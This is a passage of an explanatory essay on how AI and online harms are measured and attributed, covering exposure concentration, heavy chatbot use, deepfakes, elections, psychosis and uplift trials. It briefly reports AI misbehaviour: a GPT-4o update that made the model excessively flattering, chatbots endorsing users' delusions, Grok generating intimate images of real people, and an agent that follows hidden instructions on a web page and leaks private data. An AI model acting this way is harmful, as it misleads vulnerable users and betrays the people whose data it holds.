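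The real percentages come from a sample of 1,496 Americans. The top 1% was only about 15 people, so another sample could easily have given a figure other than 70%. Some concentration is also normal on social media. In the same sample, 1% of users accounted for 24% of exposures to posts from national news media. But other data show that exposure to dubious content is similarly concentrated. In late 2020, for example, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels.

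### Four ways to overstate exposure

Budak and colleagues list four ways in which public statistics exaggerate how much harmful content people see.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving a total without the size of the platform | Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds |
| Ignoring what else each person reads and watches | Untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, but fake news sites made up only 0.1% of a media diet that includes television |
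| Quoting an average that a few people have pulled upwards | The fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites |
| Treating engagement as viewing | Fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data |

The first example shows how different two correct figures can be. At 0.004%, one post in 25,000 came from the trolls, so someone who scrolled past 250 posts a day would have seen one every 100 days on average. The 126 million includes everyone who could have seen at least one troll post. But 0.004% is an average, so some people may have seen a great many.

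Even widely seen posts can be a tiny share of all views, so a tiny share is weak evidence of a tiny effect unless researchers also know the effect of each view. In early 2023, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States had 776.3 million views between them, which was 0.04% of all views that quarter. Measured against the same total, the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination, with 54.9 million views, would be about 0.003%. That is less than the Russian trolls' share, yet the headline may have put a large number of people off vaccination.

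### Many small effects or a few large ones

Total harm is a sum over people:

total harm = Σ (exposures of each person × average effect per exposure on that person)

If every exposure had the same effect, concentration would affect who was harmed but not the total harm. It changes the total when the effect of an exposure depends on how much the person has already seen. Two hypothetical rules for the 1,000 Twitter users show how.

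Under the first rule, each of a person's first ten exposures does one unit of harm and later ones do none, perhaps because the person is already convinced. If everyone had ten exposures, the total harm would be 10,000 units. With the concentrated exposure in the table, it can't exceed 1,200.

Under the second rule, a person's first 100 exposures cause no harm and each later one causes one unit. Equal exposure would then cause no harm, while concentrated exposure would cause 6,000 units, all to ten people.

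When a few people account for most of the exposure, that weakens a claim that the content has changed the views of a whole population and strengthens a claim that it has seriously harmed a few. Budak and colleagues draw both conclusions, citing evidence that media effects may need sustained repetition and fade quickly, which makes harm less likely for the typical user and more likely for heavy consumers. David Rothschild, a co-author who works for Microsoft, told Undark for *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* that the problem is in "extreme pockets", and that reaching these requires a different allocation of resources from research on the typical consumer.

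Vaccine news on Facebook is a case where small effects on many people probably did more damage. Allen, Watts and Rand, whose 2024 paper found the 46-fold gap between unflagged vaccine-sceptical content and flagged falsehoods, estimated the two parts of the formula separately. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the steps:

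1. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories in randomised experiments and measured the effect on people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. Other participants rated the headlines. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.
3. Using ratings and language software, the researchers predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that many people had seen on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
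4. They combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the people who had seen the link.

Flagged falsehoods had 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, according to CIDRAP. They did more damage per view than unflagged sceptical content. If effects simply add up, the unflagged content therefore needed more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million, to do 46 times as much total damage.

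The total damage is less certain than the ratio, and the researchers' estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content is exploratory. Survey participants read a headline more attentively than people scrolling through Facebook, and a lower intention to get vaccinated does not always lead to a missed vaccination. These sources of error affect both kinds of content, so they partly cancel out in the ratio. But Facebook was already limiting the spread of flagged posts, so the ratio doesn't show that falsehoods would do little harm without those limits.

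Exposure can also look more or less concentrated depending on what researchers count. Budak and colleagues cite a finding that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Yet in 2021 more than a fifth of Facebook's American users saw the Tribune's headline. The pandemic had made vaccines everyone's concern, and many definitions of vaccine-sceptical content would exclude an article from a respectable newspaper. A monitor that studied only dedicated anti-vaccine sources could correctly report that few people consumed them and still miss most of the damage.

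### Heavy chatbot users

Chatbot companies can see how use varies from person to person, but have published little about it. An exception is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It studied "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. The group included anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any one day. Automatic classifiers searched their conversations for features such as loneliness, emotional dependence and affectionate language.

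For most of these signs, the majority of about 6,000 power users showed the sign in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for loneliness may not be the same people as the top tenth for affection.

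The top tenth here is about 600 people from a group of extreme users, at a time when ChatGPT had more than 400 million users a week. It doesn't follow that one ChatGPT user in ten is emotionally involved with it. There must be emotionally involved users outside the group, including people who only type, but the study doesn't estimate how many. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the power users described themselves much as ordinary voice users did. They were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

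The project also ran a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed it. Most did little more than the minimum, but a few spent far longer. Roughly the heaviest tenth of users became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text and to different kinds of task, but participants chose how long to continue each day, so heavy use may have isolated people, or people who were becoming isolated may have used the chatbot more.

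A separate paper on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that heavy users whose conversations were practical and unemotional also tended to report dependence and problematic use. A monitor that looked only for affectionate or distressed language would miss these users.

OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as evidence that a subset of users is at risk. A weekly share doesn't show how concentrated the problem is over time. Over a year, the same 0.15% of users could have a lasting problem, or nearly 8% could each have a brief one if different people show these signs each week.

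### Conversations or people

Anthropic's study of conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions found that they were much more common in some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for such harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% in software development, which came up in roughly 40% of all conversations.

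An overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations concern relationships and the other 900 concern programming and office work. If 8 of the first group and 4 of the second are risky, the overall rate is 1.2%. If programmers and office workers then doubled their use, with the same risk per conversation, the rate would fall to 0.8%. The company could announce that risky conversations had become nearly a third less common, although the risk had not changed for people who ask about their relationships.

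The study can't show how concentrated the risk is among people, because the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Those could involve 76,000 people who each had one such conversation, or 7,600 who each had ten. In the first case the company should look for a fault that can affect anyone, while in the second it should also find a way to recognise and help a small group in serious trouble. Anthropic notes that its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, and suggests studying users across conversations to detect sustained patterns.

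Conversations also differ greatly in length. In the groups of conversations where users depended most heavily on Claude, the typical length ranged from 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Such conversations' share of the time people spend with Claude is therefore larger than their share of all conversations.

Journalists can easily turn a rate per conversation into a claim about people. In *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, Tangermann reported that one conversation in 1,300 "led to reality distortion" and described the phenomenon as affecting huge numbers of people. That rate is for severe potential for distortion, as Tangermann acknowledges later in the article, and the study did not count people. Sharma and colleagues did find signs in about one conversation in 2,100 that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They regard this as a minimum, since misled users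 rarely return to report it.

### Perpetrators and victims of sexual deepfakes

In research on misinformation, the person who sees the content is usually also the person it may harm, so one distribution describes both. The same is true of most harm from talking to a chatbot. For sexual deepfakes, researchers need separate distributions for the people who make the images and the people shown in them, and these distributions look very different.

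Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases on X in which Grok had made an intimate image of a real person on request. They traced these cases to 839 users, 4.2% of everyone in their data who had asked Grok for an image.

| Users | Approximate number of cases | Cases per user |
|---|---|---|
| 9 most active | 310 | 34 |
| 161 other repeat requesters | 547 | 3.4 |
| 669 with a single case | 669 | 1 |

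Nine people account for a fifth of the cases, and all repeat requesters together account for 56%. X could have prevented many of these images by suspending a small number of accounts early. At least 839 cases, or 55%, would still have occurred, because no one can be identified as a repeat requester at their first request.

The true concentration is probably higher than the table suggests. The researchers saw only a sample of public conversations, which can make repeat offenders look like one-time offenders. If they had sampled one conversation in ten, a user with five cases would have had a 33% chance of appearing once and an 8% chance of appearing more than once. Four-fifths of such users who appeared in the data would therefore seem to have made a single request. People who spread their requests over several accounts would cause the same error.

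The victims were far more scattered. About 86% of the cases involved only one person's image each, and the two most targeted celebrities appeared in only 28 conversations each, less than 2% of the total. The targets included actors, politicians and media figures from several continents. An AI model classed 23% of them as private individuals, but a manual check found that its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time, so that share is very rough. The researchers think it is more likely too low than too high.

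No individual dominated, but 81% of the people shown were labelled as women or as presenting as feminine, and the model that assigned this label was almost always right. Other sources show a similar imbalance. On Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, users can offer rewards for models they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 requests for deepfakes of women, 31 for deepfakes of men and one for a non-binary person. Only 24 of these 321 requests were for sexual or otherwise explicit material, so a monitor should not present the total as a count of sexual deepfakes.

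The supply of tools is concentrated too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes a core group of highly active developers who upload models that can reproduce a particular person's likeness. One user had uploaded 975 such models. A few developers can still enable a lot of harm, because anyone who downloads a model can use it to make any number of images.

A small number of perpetrators can have many victims. In UNICEF's survey, as many as one child in 25 in some countries reported that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. A few prolific offenders could have made a large share of these images, or most could come from classmates who each made one. Suspending accounts would help much more in the first case, while schools and parents would have a larger role in the second.

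### What the platforms know

The companies already hold most of the data that would answer these questions. Budak and colleagues complain that platforms rarely publish how many people see harmful content, so outsiders rely on likes and shares or on browsing data that usually leave out what people see inside mobile apps. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for access under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data to study systemic risks. X refused, so the researchers collected conversations through ten accounts created for the purpose, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. Their data don't show how many people saw each image, what users deleted, or what users made with Grok in private.

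A chatbot company could publish much of the missing information without revealing anyone's conversations. It could report how many users had one, two to five, or more than five risky conversations in a month, and what share of all risky conversations came from the top 1% of users. If it repeated this every few months, outsiders could see whether the same people remained in the top group. OpenAI has shown that this analysis is possible, since Phang and colleagues linked automatic labels to individual users over time without reading their messages.

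Budak and colleagues expect that exposure to dubious content is also concentrated in a few people outside the United States and Western Europe, but say that researchers still need to test this. They are cautious because some countries have fewer publishers and more censorship, and because platforms find it harder to detect harmful content in less common languages and often invest less in removing it. Where people have few reliable sources, a false story may reach ordinary readers as well as those who look for it. The low averages in American studies may therefore be partly due to Americans' access to reliable sources.

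Studies of chatbots have a similar gap. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and excluded power users who held a fifth or more of their conversations in other languages. Heavy emotional use might be more common where therapists are scarce or expensive, or less common where few people can afford a subscription. A company that tests its safeguards mainly in English could also have a low global rate of harmful answers but a much higher rate among, for example, Amharic speakers, who would be too few to affect the global rate.

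## Establishing that AI caused the harm

An accurate rate of harm among AI users still doesn't establish that AI caused the harm. Public statements about causes often run together four different claims. Suppose a pensioner loses £5,000 to a caller who has used AI to imitate her grandson's voice:

1. AI was present: the caller used a cloned voice.
2. AI contributed: the voice helped to convince her.
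3. The harm would not have happened without AI: she would have hung up on an ordinary stranger.
4. AI raised the total: fraudsters take more money from pensioners than they would if nobody could clone voices.

A recording of the call could establish that AI was used, and the pensioner could probably explain what convinced her. It is harder to know whether she would have fallen for another trick, such as a caller posing as her bank. Even if she wouldn't have, the fraudster might have kept ringing people until somebody else paid. In that case, AI caused her to lose her savings but did not increase the number of victims. But if easy voice cloning drew more people into committing fraud, it would increase that number, even though nobody could say which victims would otherwise have been safe.

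Incident databases mostly record that AI was present or contributed. The OECD's definition of an incident covers any event in which AI "directly or indirectly leads" to harm, so AI need only be one cause among several. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes incidents as the result of a chain of causes. An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. If it sends a user's private data to a stranger, the chain may include a web page with hidden malicious instructions, software that failed to filter them out, and the agent's mistake in following them. Investigators need the agent's activity logs and written reasoning to tell which of these mattered. Public databases seldom contain such records, because companies contribute voluntarily and the records may be sensitive.

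### The marginal effect

The marginal effect of AI is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it:

marginal effect = harm with AI − harm without AI

AI's marginal effect can be close to zero even when AI is involved in most of the harm, because people may use it to replace other methods. For example, a propaganda group that used to make 100 misleading images a year by hand might still make 100 a year, but most of them with AI.

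| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images made by hand | 100 | 30 |
| Images made with AI | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 110 |

Suppose that without AI there would have been 100 fake images, all handmade, and that with AI there are 110, of which 80 are AI-made. A monitor that counts AI fakes would report 80, but AI has added only 10 images. Even when AI images mostly replace handmade ones, the effect isn't necessarily small. If each AI image misled 20% more people than a handmade one, the harm would rise by 26%.

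A monitor can observe only the right-hand column. It has to estimate the other one, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on its assumptions. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of an error in its automated trading software. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates that closer human oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million. It assumes that a software failure would have led to harm 15% of the time under such oversight. If that figure were 50%, the same calculation would give $245 million. The calculation is a reasonable way to compare scenarios, but it can't establish what would have happened at Knight Capital.

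### What each kind of study rules out

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without AI by looking at people who did not use it, or who used it less. Two problems come up repeatedly. In reverse causation, the harm or its early stages lead people to use AI. In confounding, a third factor, such as loneliness, leads to both AI use and the harm.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it helps to rule out | What remains possible |
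|---|---|---|---|
| Case report | One person before and after using AI | That such cases never occur | Coincidence |
| Case series | Several similar cases, with no unaffected group | That the only case was a freak or a mistake | Coincidence, selective reporting |
| Survey correlation | Heavier and lighter users at one moment | That the pattern exists only in publicised cases | Reverse causation, confounding |
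| Cohort | The same people over time, starting before the harm | Most reverse causation | Confounding |
| Natural experiment | Groups that an outside event exposed to AI differently | Much confounding, if the event had nothing to do with people's risk | Other changes at the same time |
| Randomised trial | Groups that researchers formed by lot | Reverse causation and confounding | Chance, and effects that are rare, slow or different outside the trial |

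The table ranks study designs rather than individual studies. A case report can be persuasive if a patient's symptoms fade when they stop using a chatbot and return when they start again. A trial in which half the participants drop out may be weaker evidence than a good cohort study.

For surveys and cohorts, the E-value indicates how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed it in 2017. The calculation starts from the risk ratio (RR), the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who are not:

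E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

If heavy chatbot users have twice the risk of a breakdown, the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To account for the whole difference, an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both heavy use and breakdowns, each with a risk ratio of at least 3.41. If one association is weaker than that, the other has to be stronger.

Chronic insomnia could be such a factor. Suppose it multiplies the risk of a breakdown by 3.41, and that all heavy users have it but only 29% of light users do. Heavy users then have 3.41 times the risk of a good sleeper, and light users have about 1.7 times that risk on average. Heavy users therefore have twice the risk of light users, even though the chatbot has no effect. A factor of this strength won't always be enough to explain a doubled risk. If half of heavy users and 15% of light users had insomnia, the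 risk ratio would be only about 1.6.

A high E-value makes confounding a less convincing explanation, but readers still have to judge whether a confounder that strong is likely to exist. The E-value also doesn't account for reverse causation or a biased sample.

### Elections: the predictions for 2024

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says 2024 was supposed to be Americans' "first AI election". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. The best-known American fake that year was a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice, which told voters in the New Hampshire primary to wait until November to vote. The American Prospect (2026) says the feared "AI apocalypse" did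 not arrive and describes the robocall's impact as limited.

Simon and Altay argue that AI had little influence because changing people's votes is difficult by any method. Most voters have long-standing loyalties, and campaigns compete for their attention with everything else they read and watch. Kalla and Broockman, whose work they quote, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or attitudes to the candidates. An eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters did affect turnout, though far less than pundits tend to assume.

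These experiments give good reason to expect that one more advertisement will change few votes, whether a person or a program made it. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which can answer a voter's particular objections. For a 2025 paper in Nature, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

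Because participants were randomly assigned, the conversations almost certainly changed what they told the researchers. But they had agreed to take part, while a campaign would first have to persuade its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot. Part of the effect also faded within weeks, and a change on an attitude scale doesn't always change a vote. The experiments therefore show that AI can contribute to persuasion under favourable conditions, but not how many votes it changed in 2024.

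The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan tested for substitution more directly. They examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 collected by WIRED magazine and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the deceptive ones, they concluded that people could have produced something similar without AI at modest cost. They also cited evidence that "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or a misleading caption, were much more common than AI fakes.

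A reader who also writes for WIRED objected that the collection contains only known fakes and misses the AI content that nobody recognises. This is a serious objection to any estimate of how common deepfakes are. It also weakens the argument about cost, because the fakes that people notice are probably cruder than average, and crude fakes are the easiest to reproduce by hand. But a fake that changed a national election would probably have to reach a very large audience, and journalists and opponents would then have examined it closely. The collection is more likely to miss many fakes with small audiences, such as messages in private groups, than one that decided a national election.

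### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more in the November 2026 US midterm elections than in the 2024 cycle. At the start of September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 political ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI. By October, the project had counted 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its estimate was "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

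These figures are strong evidence that AI was present, because better detection can hardly explain an increase of that size. But they measure the cost of showing advertisements that contained AI, and campaigns would probably have spent most of this money on other advertisements if AI had not been available. The $187 million is also a little over 1% of the more than $15 billion that campaigns and other groups spent in the 2024 cycle.

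Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the AI advertisements, and the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. The Democrats also did better than the polls had predicted, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review by a company that monitors social media. But the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, so these results do not show that the advertisements failed, although the headline of CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to try provocative advertisements, in which case bad prospects would lead to AI use rather than the other way round. A better test would randomly choose which of several similar areas see an advertisement and then compare the votes.

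Several of the best-known advertisements were about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity showed a lifelike Talarico in scenes that never took place. In another video, posted by the official Senate Republicans account on X, an AI version of Talarico read old tweets aloud. An actor could have read the tweets, so AI may have added little to that video. Convincing footage of Talarico in an invented scene would have been much harder to make without AI.

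KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on an experiment at Utah Valley University. The headline finding could support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a campaign already has genuine footage that makes the same point. If it does, an equally effective deepfake adds nothing. Otherwise, the deepfake gives the campaign a form of attack it previously lacked.

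Political consultants have found that AI advertisements might backfire. Their foundation added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, and viewers who saw a disclaimer trusted the content less (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*). But this experiment measured the effect of the label, and most voters never saw one. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

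Voters can also get wrong information from chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for election information. More people probably saw AI answers without asking for them. In a survey by the consultants' foundation, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. When Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI search summaries on how, when and where to vote, most kinds of answer were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, but accuracy was lower in Spanish.

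The marginal effect of the wrong answers depends on what voters would have done otherwise. A source that is wrong one time in fifteen may be an improvement for a voter who would have guessed, but it is worse for one who would have checked the county's official website. An audit of the answers alone can't show what a voter would have done.

Tests of what chatbots will do are even further from evidence of harm. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots with election falsehoods. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI stopped, that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 of their fabricated stories in news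 outlets. AI clearly contributed to that operation. But propagandists had placed stories by invented journalists before ChatGPT existed, and the number of stories doesn't show how many voters read or believed them.

Experts told CNA that the real damage may lie in deeper divisions and lost trust. Open Measures observed many rumours of election fraud around polling day, which faded after President Trump told reporters he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. This fits Simon and Altay's view that politicians' conduct matters more than AI, although the rumours might have faded anyway. Their fading is weak evidence about trust, which could decline slowly over several elections without visible disruption after any one of them.

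### Chatbots and psychosis

Case reports were the first evidence that chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis. Buck and Maheux summarise several from the press in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. A 29-year-old mother of two came to believe that ChatGPT enabled "interdimensional communication". A 35-year-old man with a history of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder became obsessed with an AI character called Juliet. He came to believe that OpenAI's executives had killed her, and he threatened to kill them. He died after attacking police with a knife.

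AI was present in both cases and supplied much of the content of the delusions, but that doesn't establish that it caused the illness. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television. The man might have had another episode in 2025 without a chatbot, perhaps about a television presenter. Even if so, the chatbot could have made the episode longer or more dangerous, for instance by agreeing with him. A monitor that records only whether AI "caused psychosis" would miss those effects.

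In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and his colleagues later searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region's psychiatric services and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most commonly delusions.

This is better evidence than press reports because the cases come from a defined group of patients and from clinicians who knew them. It is still a case series. The clinicians recorded what seemed to be happening, and the researchers did not compare these patients with similar ones who had never used a chatbot. The 38 are about 1 in 1,400 of the patients, but that rate is unreliable because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and so probably missed cases, and because some of the 38 may have deteriorated for other reasons.

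Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analysed 952 responses. They used a standard questionnaire about early signs of psychosis to divide people into elevated-risk and low-risk groups. A high score justifies a proper examination but is not a diagnosis. Among the 846 people who had used generative AI, 241 were in the elevated-risk group.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
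|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
| Spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 (2.24 to 4.24) |

People at elevated risk used AI more often but were not clearly more likely to have long sessions, although the paper's abstract lists long use among the significant differences. People who had never used AI had about the same average symptom score as those who had. That is some evidence against a large effect of merely using a chatbot, but that comparison includes only 106 people who never had.

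Calculating an E-value here requires treating AI use as the exposure and psychosis risk as the outcome. Of the people who used AI several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the others. The risk ratio is therefore 1.8, which gives an E-value of about 3. The lower end of the risk ratio's 95% confidence interval, about 1.45, gives an E-value of 2.3. Using the published odds ratio of 2.56 in the formula would give 4.6, which is too high because odds ratios exaggerate risk ratios when an outcome is common.

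A single confounder would therefore have to be fairly strong, but loneliness, poor sleep and cannabis use might together be strong enough. The E-value also can't rule out reverse causation. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and look for an explanation of strange experiences, and a chatbot is available all night. These early symptoms typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties, the age group in the survey. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that symptoms may lead to AI use, AI use may lead to symptoms, or a third factor may lead to both.

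They also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each of the 16 statements on their list. The statement with 30.7% agreement was that AI is basically a way for the powerful to try to control the world, which 14.7% of the low-risk group also believed. For some respondents this may simply be a political opinion, so it would be a mistake to report that almost a third of the elevated-risk young people had delusions about AI. Other statements are closer to psychosis. For example, 24.1% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI helps them understand secret messages meant only for them, compared with 6.9% of the low-risk group.

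Buck and Maheux call for longitudinal research, and a cohort study that measured symptoms before people became heavy users could establish which came first. At the background rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about 90,000 heavy users and 90,000 other people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 6 million people in each group. Smaller cohorts could follow milder symptoms, which are much more common.

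A change to a chatbot could also provide a natural experiment. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Users had not chosen the update, so a sudden rise in psychiatric emergencies during those days would be hard to attribute to the kind of people who use chatbots. But delusions often develop over weeks, and a few days of extra flattery might not cause a visible rise even if flattery is harmful. A company could learn more by randomly giving some users a version that challenges strange beliefs more firmly, if independent clinicians approved and supervised the trial.

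For now, there is fairly good evidence that chatbots contribute to some people's delusions, because doctors and journalists have found cases in which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the user's delusions. There is much less evidence that chatbots have raised the total number of people with psychosis.

### Can AI help novices do skilled work?

Researchers run "uplift" trials to find out, before a disaster happens, whether AI makes dangerous skills easier to acquire. They randomly assign novices to work either with AI or with only ordinary internet access, then compare the groups' performance. The difference measures AI's marginal effect on ability, but not on actual harm.

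The research group Active Site ran such a trial in the summer of 2025, testing 153 novices on biology laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

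Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio got a very different result when novices answered biology questions at a computer. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four tests where the two groups were compared.

The two results are compatible because answering a question and carrying out a procedure by hand require different skills, and AI may help much more with the first. A headline about either trial alone would mislead. "AI gives novices no help in the laboratory" overstates the evidence from a small trial, and "AI turns novices into experts" is unsupported because accurate answers don't demonstrate practical ability. Neither trial measured how many people would try to misuse such skills, so neither can be used to estimate the number of attacks.

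### When a study finds no effect

How strongly a null result supports the claim that AI does no harm depends on what the study could have detected. In Active Site's trial, about five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. Even if AI had doubled the chance of success, a trial of that size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is more informative than the phrase "no significant effect", because it includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling.

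The same problem affects studies of rare harms. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. At the background rate, 0.02 new cases of psychotic disorder would be expected in a group that size over that period. Even at ten times that rate, there would probably have been none. The trial was a reasonable test of common outcomes such as loneliness, but an absence of psychosis would not have shown that ChatGPT doesn't cause it.

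A null result also applies only to the model tested. Active Site's participants used mid-2025 models, and a company that cited the trial in late 2026 as evidence about its newest model would be assuming that the newer model's extra capability made no difference. The argument from the 2024 elections has the same weakness. Simon and Altay's review is good evidence that the predictions for that year were exaggerated, and their points about voters' loyalties and limited attention should hold for some time. But the review can't show how persuasive later systems are, or what happens when many more voters consult them.

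Sometimes the effect reaches the control group too. If deepfakes have made everyone less willing to believe genuine videos, an experiment that shows a deepfake to half its participants would find no difference in trust between the groups, because both were distrustful before it began. Similarly, participants who saw no political ads on Facebook in 2020 still talked to friends and followed journalists who had seen them. Comparing regions or countries can detect such general effects, but these comparisons are more prone to confounding.

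Null results can still be informative. A large study with a narrow interval around zero can rule out effects big enough to matter. The pooled experiments on conventional campaigning, for example, largely rule out big shifts in votes. Someone who dismisses every null result as underpowered, out of date or contaminated has a belief that no study could change.

### Small effects in large populations

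Defenders of misinformation research argue that small average effects can still matter in large populations or close contests. The arithmetic for large populations is sound. If AI persuaded one voter in a thousand to switch sides, 100,000 out of 100 million voters would switch, but a trial would need about 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The effect still has to be real, and a trial's inability to detect it is not evidence that it exists. It also has to favour one side, because if both parties use AI equally well, most of the switches may cancel out.

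An even smaller effect can change the result of a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Al Gore would have won if 269 of Bush's voters, or about one in every 22,000 people who voted, had chosen him instead. No trial could detect so small an effect. But many other things, including the weather, could also have moved 269 votes, so the narrow margin is not a reason to single out any one of them.

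Political scientists did establish one cause in Florida. Palm Beach County used a confusing "butterfly" ballot, and Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated that it led more than 2,000 Democrats to vote for Pat Buchanan, a minor conservative candidate, by mistake. Absentee voters in the same county used a different ballot and were much less likely to choose Buchanan, which gave the researchers a natural experiment. Attributing a close result to AI would require an equally good comparison, such as one between two similar groups of voters, only one of which could have seen the fake.

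## Why alarming claims spread, and who gains from reassurance

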